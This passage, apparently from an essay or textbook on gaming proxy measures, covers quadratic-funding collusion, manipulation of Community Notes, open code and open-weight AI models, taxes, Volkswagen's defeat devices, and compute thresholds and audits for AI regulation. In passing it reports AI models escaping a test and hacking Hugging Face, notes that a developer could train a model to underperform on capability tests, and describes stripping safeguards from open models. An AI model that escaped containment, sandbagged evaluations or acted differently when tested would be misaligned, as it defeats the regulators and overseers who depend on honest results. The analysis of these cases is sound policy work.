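Real people can achieve the same effect by colluding. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two people who each have a project and £100, and who each give £50 to both projects. Each project receives £200, so each person gains £100. If only one keeps the bargain, that person's project receives £50, a loss of £50. This risk discourages collusion in a single round, but over repeated rounds people can punish a partner who cheats.

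### Defences in real funding rounds

The funding platform Gitcoin has used quadratic funding for open-source software and other public goods. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), its rounds admit only projects that people have vetted, and usually share out a fixed pool of $50,000 to $200,000. A fixed pool limits the sponsor's loss, but honest projects bear the loss instead. Suppose a pool of £1,000 is divided in proportion to the match that the formula would give each project. A community garden has ten donors who give £10 each, and a rival project has one donor who gives £100. The garden gets the whole pool. If the rival's donor splits the £100 equally among ten false identities, the formula gives both projects the same match, and the garden loses £500.

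Gitcoin also checks identities through its Passport system, which requires users to link social media accounts and pay some digital tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). The survey concludes that Gitcoin gained its new voting rule but lost some decentralisation, since a management team runs the checks. *New Online Communities* (2023) proposes detecting false identities automatically from accounts' voting patterns. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), an earlier version of the original proposal, Buterin and colleagues suggest auditing small groups that make large gifts and setting penalties much larger than the fraud. They regard collusion as harder to stop than false identities. Friends who support each other's good projects can look much like a colluding group, so deterring collusion may also discourage the community that the scheme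 was meant to build.

Preventing people from splitting their identities doesn't prevent collusion. Optimism, a blockchain network, has used votes to reward useful projects, and its voters can't divide their tokens among many accounts. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines quadratic voting for this scheme, in which a voter's support for a project equals the square root of the tokens they allocate to it. A voter who puts 100 tokens on one project gives it 10 votes. If two voters with different favourites each put 50 tokens on each of the two projects, both projects get 14.1 votes.

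### Who controls a decentralised network

Many blockchain organisations let people vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. Holders gain nothing by splitting their tokens between accounts under this rule, but the richest have the most power. Quadratic voting is meant to reduce that power, but can increase it if they can create accounts cheaply. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculates what an attacker would have to spend to outvote the honest voters in five organisations. For Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the cost falls from about $300 million under proportional voting to $74,900 under quadratic voting with split accounts. Held in one account, tokens worth $74,900 would provide only 0.38% of the votes needed. These figures are calculations, not records of attacks, and a visible attack might bring out more honest voters.

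Power can also build up outside the votes. Bodó and colleagues explain that Bitcoin miners, who earn rewards for securing the network, have an advantage where electricity is cheap. Influence over when to change the network's rules tends to go to people with the time, money and reputation to take part in the decision. The evidence is mainly qualitative, so it shows how power becomes concentrated but not how concentrated it is in a typical network.

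*Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance* describes a vote at The Graph, a data service, in which 99.72% of the voting tokens supported a technical change. A council of representatives still delayed it because people had raised concerns since the vote. The council was a more centralized authority than the token holders, but it gave several groups a say and could consider objections that the vote count did not reflect.

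The same article describes Kleros, an online court that settled bets on the 2020 US election by ruling on whether Joe Biden would win. Jurors put down tokens and could earn rewards for choosing the winning answer, so agreement with other jurors stood in for truth. This worked in this case, but a juror who expects the others to be wrong has a reason to give the same wrong answer. The article argues that economic incentives need political institutions around them where people can discuss the common good.

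Simpler rules may leave less room for manipulation. *Central Planning as Overfitting* (Weyl and Buterin, 2018) suggests judging how centrally planned a system is by counting the "knobs" its designers can adjust. With fewer knobs, insiders have fewer ways to favour their friends, and designers are less likely to fit the rules too closely to past cases. The quadratic formula has almost no knobs, but Gitcoin's organisers still have to decide which projects may enter, who counts as a person and how much money to share out.

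### When spreading decisions helps

Spreading decisions works best when the people who decide know something that central managers don't and bear most of the consequences. A clinic, for example, can sensibly set its own opening hours. Ambulance diversions are different, because Southside hospital could raise its four-hour figure by sending patients to Northside. If Northside does the same, patients travel further and neither hospital gains.

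People with different aims also need a real choice. A patient with only one hospital within fifty miles can't reward better pain relief by going elsewhere. Where hospitals compete, the measure they compete on should be close to what patients need, and staff who care about patients should be able to put them first without losing their jobs over one bad quarter. If votes or donations decide the outcome, the organisers need a way to check that each participant is a different real person and to detect collusion.

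Finally, an overseer has to watch the combined result and have the authority to step in, because each hospital can do its own part well while none takes responsibility for some patients. The overseer needs objectives too, and the hospitals may also game those. But it can leave many of the trade-offs to the people they affect and concentrate on harms that no single party has a reason to count.

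## Opening code, models and measures to the public

An overseer can miss a problem, or have a reason to ignore it. If the system is open, patients, journalists and researchers can look for problems too. But "open" can mean several things. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program has learned from past records how to maximise the share of patients who leave A&E within four hours. The program stores what it learned in its weights, which are numbers that are set during training and determine how it responds.

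| What the hospital opens | What outsiders can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | Notice that it ignores the length of a wait after four hours | See whether anyone is gaming it |
| The code | See how the program handles patients | Confirm that the hospital runs this version with these settings |
| The data | Look for departure times that bunch just before four hours | Study anything that nobody recorded |
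| The weights | Run the program and test it on rare cases | Find out which records shaped it |
| The right to change it | Build a version that also counts pain | Make the hospital use their version |

Publishing the measure and the code mainly helps people find features the measure omits, but they usually need data to expose gaming. A group with different priorities needs a working copy and permission to change it.

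*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) also classifies AI models component by component, because developers often release some parts and keep others. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models. Its September 2026 report counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Some licences also restrict what people may do with the weights. Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

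### Anyone can check a public rule, and anyone can game it

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see. A researcher named Messing soon reported some of the weightings from an accompanying file. One reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the author of the post engaged with it. These figures could help a critic argue that the site rewards quarrels, or encourage someone who wanted attention to start one. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that commentary on a larger 2025 release consisted mostly of informal posts that tried to reverse-engineer the algorithm or help people reach a bigger audience.

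Whether publishing a measure reduces gaming depends on how many more people game it as a result and how much sooner its flaws are fixed. Suppose five hospitals discover a loophole in a secret formula and use it for three years before the ministry notices. That is 180 hospital-months of gaming. If the formula were public, 60 hospitals might use the loophole, but a patients' group might also spot it. If the ministry then closed the loophole after two months, the total would be 120 hospital-months. If it took six months, the total would be 360, and secrecy would have been better. Publishing a measure therefore makes most sense for an organisation that can and will revise it quickly.

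### Why ciphers can be public

Designers of security systems have long preferred openness. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American standards agency NIST chose AES, now one of the most widely used ciphers, through a public contest in which cryptographers tried to break one another's designs. But openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will look carefully. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, open-source software that protects much of the web's traffic, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

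A cipher can be public because its key stays secret, and the owner can replace a stolen key without redesigning the cipher. Most measures have no secret part. A manager who knows that moving a patient to a corridor stops the waiting-time clock already knows enough to game the measure. Designers can sometimes keep part of a measure secret. For example, an exam board can publish the syllabus but not the questions, and auditors can publish their methods but not which records they will check.

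Open security also depends on fixes reaching users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. As AI makes these attacks cheaper to develop, developers have more reason to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

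### How Community Notes measures agreement

X's Community Notes lets users attach a short correction or explanation to a misleading post. Other users rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows the note to everyone only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems. X publishes both the code and the ratings for Community Notes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study how someone might manipulate the result.

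The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average rating across the system.
- i_u is how generous user u tends to be.
- i_n is how helpful note n seems once the other terms have explained what they can.
- f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints.

The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. People who rate notes alike therefore end up close together on the scale, without anyone labeling them as left or right. A note qualifies if i_n exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

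Suppose μ is 0.4, every user is equally generous, and we ignore the penalty. Of 100 raters, 90 have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. Everyone rates each of two notes as helpful or not helpful.

| | Helpful votes from the 90 | Helpful votes from the 10 | Overall approval | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Note B | 72 | 9 | 81% | 0.45 |

X would show only Note B, although more people liked Note A. The two groups' average ratings of Note A are 1 and 0. The viewpoint term explains the difference, which leaves the midpoint, 0.5, and subtracting μ gives an i_n of 0.10. For Note B the averages are 0.8 and 0.9, so the midpoint is 0.85 and i_n is 0.45. The size of each group makes no difference here, so a million more supporters at +1 wouldn't get Note A published.

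Selvam and colleagues cite studies finding that Community Notes reduces the spread of misinformation and increases trust in fact-checking. But most notes never appear. By January 2025, users had written 1.85 million notes, of which 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Agreement is also a proxy for accuracy. If a note is correct but one side refuses to accept it, the note stays hidden, and publishing the code doesn't change that.

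### Faking agreement

In the example, an attacker could get Note A published with 16 accounts that seem to hold the minority view. If all 16 rate the note as helpful, 16 of the 26 votes at −1 are helpful, an average of about 0.62. This raises the midpoint to 0.81 and i_n to 0.41, just over the threshold.

To place an account at −1, the attacker rates other notes as someone with that viewpoint would, which requires knowing where those notes lie on the scale. X releases the ratings only after 48 hours, so Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to predict each note's position from its text. They then simulated 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 notes. The accounts ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers most of the range that real users occupy. The 48-hour delay was therefore a weak defence, because an attacker could estimate the notes' positions without the ratings.

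The researchers looked at notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, and calculated that fewer than ten well-placed ratings could lift up to 10.7% of them over the threshold. They tested only the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and may wait for more ratings before it settles a note's status, so the figure doesn't show how often an attack on the full system would succeed.

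They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score and so help to publish it. Suppose a note's raters all lean the same way, half with viewpoints at 0.5 and half at 1, and both halves give it an average rating of 0.5. Its i_n is then 0.10. If more accounts at 1 rate it "not helpful" and pull the average there down to 0.3, the best-fitting line now falls as viewpoints become more extreme. The line reaches 0.7 when extended back to the middle of the scale, so i_n rises to 0.30.

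Attackers can also try to hide notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that bad raters can reduce the number of published notes from a group they target. A sudden drop could be a warning sign, but to spot it, X would need to know which notes belong to the group. The algorithm's estimates of a note's viewpoint can be inaccurate, so the paper recommends checking them with an outside method.

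The public code and ratings help both attackers and defenders. X has since added defences against the attack that Selvam and colleagues describe. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, so the fix was only partly the work of outsiders. But anyone can rerun the analysis on the public data, which would be impossible if X had only announced that it had found and fixed a problem.

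### What X's recommendation code revealed

X said its 2023 release would let outsiders "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer tested how much of this an outsider could do with the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They ignored code that the live pipeline no longer reaches. Otherwise, they would have mistaken 36 references to leftover 2023 settings for missing information.

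The release does show the overall design. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for a user, predicts how the user will respond to each, removes those that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts into four classes by how much an outsider can learn about them:

- **Fully inspectable:** the logic and the numbers are both public, as in the formula that converts an account's reputation to a score from 0 to 100.
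- **Dependent on hidden settings:** the code reduces the score of posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. It multiplies the score by 0.75 by default, but X can set a different figure in the live system.
- **Interface only:** the code requests labels for a post from Grok, X's language model, but how Grok chooses them isn't public.
- **Opaque:** the code names an internal table of "evergreen" posts and gives no further information about it.

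The parts that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the rest belong to the last two classes. The researchers found 13 places where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. The 2025 version made the problem worse by giving Grok a larger role in moderation and ranking, since outsiders can read the request sent to Grok but not Grok's instructions or weights.

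An outsider can therefore check that X has a rule for posts from strangers, but not how strongly it applies the rule today. As with any such release, outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code the company runs. Releasing the 13 missing pieces wouldn't change this. Someone would have to compare the published version with the live system, for example by checking whether both rank the same posts in the same order.

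The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms to study risks to society, and nothing in that provision excludes source code. The Act also requires these platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't use profiling, which gives users a small choice between objectives. Publishing the code alone doesn't give them that choice, because people can copy and change X's code, but the timeline on X will still follow X's version.

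### Open models and the balance of power

Anyone who has an AI model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it for a different purpose and keep using it if the developer changes its plans. They can also test claims about the model. For example, the course project that looked for reward-seeking in Olmo 3 needed access to an open model.

Eiras and colleagues argue that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, even for future systems far more capable than today's. They think openness would make an existential catastrophe less likely, mainly because more people could work on making such systems behave as intended and because access to the technology would help maintain a balance of power. If only one company could run the most capable system, everyone else would be subject to its objective and its mistakes. Many groups with similar systems could pursue other aims and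 resist a single dominant one. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that debate about such systems is highly speculative.

This argument requires open models to be nearly as good as closed ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Using different tests, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

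A rival three months behind may be close enough to compete in ordinary business, but three months could be decisive in a conflict where one side can find and exploit software flaws before the other can repair them. People also need hardware to use the weights. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised processors. Tom's Hardware notes that the best open models able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top. Releasing the largest models therefore spreads power mainly among companies, governments and well-funded laboratories, though smaller groups can rent access from whichever host they prefer.

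### Misuse and irreversible release

A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and block people who make them. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, they can remove its safeguards, and some open models have few to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

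Attackers are already using open models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast that AI tools would make hacking available to more states and other groups, and in November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* explains that the attackers combine security-testing software with either cheap, efficient open models or access to AI models bought from illegal resellers. Banning open models would therefore remove only one of these sources. Without a breakdown by source, we can't tell how many of the attacks open models made possible.

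The attacks were faster and more persistent, but no more ingenious. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, they exploited simple weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, which AI tools can now find in minutes. The cyber centre advised organisations to get basic security right, which they need to do whether the attacker's model is open or closed.

Open models can help defenders too. When attackers targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used an open GLM model instead, @IT reports. Developers of closed models could also keep safeguards from obstructing legitimate work like this by giving verified defenders special access.

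*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, no longer matters because of progress in open models. That seems right if the aim is to keep such abilities from criminals permanently. But if open models take another six months to catch up, defenders can use the restricted model in the meantime to find and repair weaknesses. How much this helps depends on whether they install the repairs before open models catch up.

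The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can undo a release. After researchers found a weakness in the Community Notes algorithm, X could change the algorithm for every user. A developer who finds a dangerous ability in an open model can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone switch to it. Eiras and colleagues count this as a disadvantage. They would regulate improper use to deal with harm, and hold developers liable for illegal use only if the developers had built the model to encourage it. Such regulation could deter a company with a reputation to protect, or a person the police can identify. It would do much less to deter an anonymous attacker in another country, who could keep using the original model after its developer had withdrawn it.

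## Regulating with rules that can themselves be gamed

Outsiders who find a problem in an open system usually can't make its owner fix it, but a government can, in two basic ways. It can put a price on a harm, so that the people who cause it have to count it in their objective, or it can forbid the harm, whatever their objective is.

Neither a tax nor a ban requires a complete cost function. To tax river pollution, a government needs a price for pollution but not a ranking of every possible state of society, and to ban pollution it doesn't even need the price. Either way, the government has to describe the harm in terms an inspector can check, and people can game that description like any other proxy.

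### The operator's goals and society's

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues the goals of the person or company operating it. They call it socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects.

In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed because the objective left out something Mark cares about, and a better measure would help. If Mark finds out and changes nothing, the system is doing what its operator wants, and Mark has no reason to adopt a better measure. Improving a proxy only helps if whoever sets it wants to serve the goal, and regulation is mainly for cases where they don't.

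The polarisation is an externality, because it falls on people who never agreed to it. But Korinek and Balwit don't want governments to eliminate every externality. A company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and most societies allow this because consumers gain. Someone therefore has to decide which harms count. Korinek and Balwit suggest holding AI systems to the choices people broadly agree on, such as not discriminating against minorities, and leaving the rest to politics or the operator.

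Until recently, governments regulated only the people and companies that operate systems, and relied on them to control those systems. Korinek and Balwit also want rules for the systems themselves, where harm can be easier to measure. An inspector would struggle to prove that one loan officer is biased, but could test a lending algorithm on thousands of invented applicants who differ only in ethnicity.

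New abilities can also open gaps in old laws. When surveillance took many hours of work, governments could watch only important suspects, so citizens hardly needed a law against mass surveillance. They need one now because AI has greatly reduced the work involved.

### Pricing one harm and not another

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that governments could correct externalities with taxes. If each tonne of waste does £50 of damage downstream, a tax of £50 a tonne gives a paper mill a reason to stop dumping whenever stopping would cost it less than the tax. The government doesn't have to know how the mill would stop.

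A tax can backfire if it covers only one of several harms. Suppose a data centre can choose between three cooling systems. The table shows the yearly costs of each system in millions of pounds, including the harm to neighbours from electricity and water use.

| Cooling system | Operator's cost | Harm from electricity use | Harm from water use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic air cooling | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
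| Efficient air cooling | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Evaporative cooling | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.00 |

Without a tax, the operator chooses basic air cooling, which costs it least. If the government taxes electricity use by the harm it does, basic air cooling costs the operator £1.60 million, efficient air cooling £1.45 million and evaporative cooling £1.30 million. The operator switches to evaporative cooling, and the total cost to society rises from £1.60 million to £2 million. (The total leaves out the tax itself, because the government gains what the operator pays.)

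The tax made electricity part of the operator's objective but left water as an omitted feature, so the operator hasn't cheated. Taxing both harms would lead the operator to choose efficient air cooling, which is best for everyone together. So would taxing electricity and limiting how much water a data centre may use.

Real data centres put pressure on both supplies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that an Ohio utility told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A tax on electricity use would encourage data centres to use less. Households may also end up paying for capacity that data centres reserve but don't use, and a tax on reserved capacity would encourage data centres to predict their needs better.

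Utilities already meter electricity and water, so these taxes would be fairly easy to collect. Separating the electricity and water used by AI from that used by, say, an ordinary search engine is much harder, and companies could move their computing to places with lower taxes. Faivre and Cen also think taxes may be poorly suited to some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A company that pays a tax on discrimination can keep discriminating, so a government that regards equal treatment as a right will forbid discrimination instead.

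### What each kind of rule has to measure

| Rule | What someone has to measure | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective tax | How much of the activity a firm does, and the harm per unit | Switch to a harm that nobody taxes |
| Fixed limit | Whether the firm is over the line | Behave well only during the test |
| Required process | Whether the firm took the required steps | Complete the paperwork and ignore it |
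| Audit | Whether the firm did what it reported | Hire a lenient auditor |
| Liability | The harm done, and who caused it | Hide the cause, or have too little money to pay |

The choice between a tax and a limit depends partly on what the regulator doesn't know. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared the two when the regulator is unsure what it would cost firms to reduce a harm. Suppose a river can absorb 100 tonnes of waste a year, and any more kills the fish. A limit of 100 tonnes protects the fish whatever the firms' costs are, whereas a tax protects them only if the regulator correctly guesses how much the firms will cut in response. But if every tonne does £50 of damage, a tax of £50 per tonne is right whatever the firms' costs are, but the best limit depends on those costs.

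A required process can help when the regulator doesn't know what a safe result would look like. Korinek and Balwit propose impact assessments for AI, modelled on the environmental assessments that US agencies carry out before they build a highway or an airport. A company that has had to look for harms can't easily claim later that it didn't know about them, but it can still commission a thorough assessment and change nothing.

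Liability requires the least foresight, because a court considers only harm that has already happened. It works badly when the damage exceeds the company's value. Suppose a company worth £1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage, and could remove the risk for £50 million a year. The safeguard would save society £100 million a year on average. But the company can lose no more than £1 billion, so the safeguard would save it only £10 million a year, and the company won't buy it. The government could require the company to insure against the whole £10 billion. Without the safeguard, the insurer would charge at least £100 million a year, so the company would have a reason to install it.

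### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. American regulators limited these emissions to 0.07 grams a mile for the cars Volkswagen wanted to sell in the United States. They relied on a laboratory test in which the car's wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The regulators wanted cleaner air and used the test result as a proxy for it.

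From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software that recognised the emissions test from signals such as the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold nearly half a million of these cars in the United States, and about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

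The researchers who exposed this were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, knew that European diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected American models to be cleaner because the American limits were stricter, and it commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test them. The engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on public roads. In their 2014 results, a BMW mostly stayed within the limit, while a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in a Californian regulator's laboratory.

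Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but regulators retested the cars and found little improvement. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

Passing the test was no defence for Volkswagen, because American law also banned "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emissions controls in normal driving. Prosecutors therefore didn't need a rule against its particular method. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, having already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. This ban was less useful against legal gaming. The same research group estimated that the gap between official and real fuel consumption in Europe grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015, partly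 because carmakers chose the most favourable test conditions the rules allowed.

Regulators then made the tests harder to recognise. The US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests without describing them in advance. Since September 2017, new models in the European Union have also had to pass a test on public roads, which officials had begun to develop before the scandal. The road test is still a proxy, since it covers only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles. But a car that runs its emission controls properly throughout that range will be clean on most journeys, so a carmaker that games the new test will still cut pollution much more than one that gamed the old test.

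### Computing thresholds for AI models

Laws on the most capable AI models mostly apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26, and its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and the law that Illinois passed in 2026 use the same revenue test, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

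Legislators want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. They chose training compute as a proxy because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because it used to track ability well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each major model used far more compute than the last, and that the gains were so consistent that researchers called the pattern "scaling laws". Each new GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before.

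The pattern broke when developers found ways to improve a model that took less computing, including more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10^27 operations. Models can also do better by reasoning for longer when someone uses them, and a threshold for training doesn't count that computing.

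Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed in December that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家 reports that many used far fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, Anthropic has confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26.

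That possibility matters because a company becomes a "frontier developer" in California once it trains a single model above the threshold. Anthropic would still have to follow the law, but it wouldn't have to publish the safety report when it released a smaller model, however capable.

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the hack. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the computing threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has recommended since June that lawmakers lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs for large developers.

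None of this shows that anyone gamed the threshold. Developers had strong commercial reasons to train models more cheaply, and their success weakened the old relationship between computing and ability. Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, and a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally able model would take 10^25 in just over two years, and lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again.

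The revenue test is a proxy for whether a company can afford to comply. It spares small firms and universities the cost of lawyers and reports. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory could build a very capable model before selling anything. Legislators anticipated one easy way around the test and counted affiliates' revenue, so a company that earns $800 million cannot avoid the test by splitting into two companies that earn $400 million each.

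### Other ways to decide which models to regulate

One alternative is pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist wants to use as the basis for a shared cap. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in how efficiently developers pretrain their models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows the loss falling from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

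Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses on OpenAI's graph, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Loss also depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so a regulator would struggle to compare companies.

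Testing what models can do comes closer to measuring what the law is meant to regulate. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, combines many benchmarks into one scale. But the tests can be very imprecise for the strongest models. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. If a law applied to models that could complete 24-hour tasks, nobody could be confident whether it covered this model. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test to avoid regulation. And the results arrive only after training, when the developer may already be using the model internally.

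A law can instead use computing as a first guess at a model's risk and allow that guess to be corrected. Under the EU's Act, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, and a developer above the line can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. Developers therefore have less reason to game the threshold, since staying just below it doesn't guarantee an exemption. But this approach relies more on officials' judgement, and on their having enough information to notice a dangerous model that nobody has reported.

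### Audits that developers pay for

From January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that each developer must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The auditor checks whether the developer complies. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* adds that state officials will receive the full report and the public will receive a redacted summary.

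Because the developer writes the framework, it largely chooses the standard that the auditor applies. A developer that promises ten demanding tests and runs nine will fail the audit, while one that promises two easy tests and runs both will pass. The audit can still show whether a developer keeps its word, which outsiders currently have little means of checking. But if ambitious promises make an audit harder to pass, developers have a reason to make vaguer ones.

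The technology industry objected to the audits for a related reason. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, quotes a representative of the trade group TechNet who feared that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work. These firms can probably check documents and procedures, but without agreed standards, two competent auditors could still reach different conclusions about whether a safeguard is adequate.

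The penalties are also small. The maximum is $3 million, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. If delaying a new model would cost more than that, the fine alone is unlikely to deter a violation. Bad publicity or losing a cautious customer might matter more.

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. A METR employee told California's senate that staff at auditing organisations are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel of experts advising the state's governor has recommended that California license auditors and consider having the state assign them to companies. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI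 Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the governor has already signed laws to create a register of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that verify AI safety.

Evidence from another industry suggests that assigning auditors can work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that instead assigned auditors at random to about half of the participating factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, though, and rechecking works only if a second auditor can tell that the first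 was wrong.

### Correcting a bad rule

One strong argument against regulation is that regulators often learn what a technology can do from the companies that sell it. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with those companies for AI experts. They suggest funding oversight with an AI tax, which would help pay salaries but could also make the regulator's budget depend on the industry's growth.

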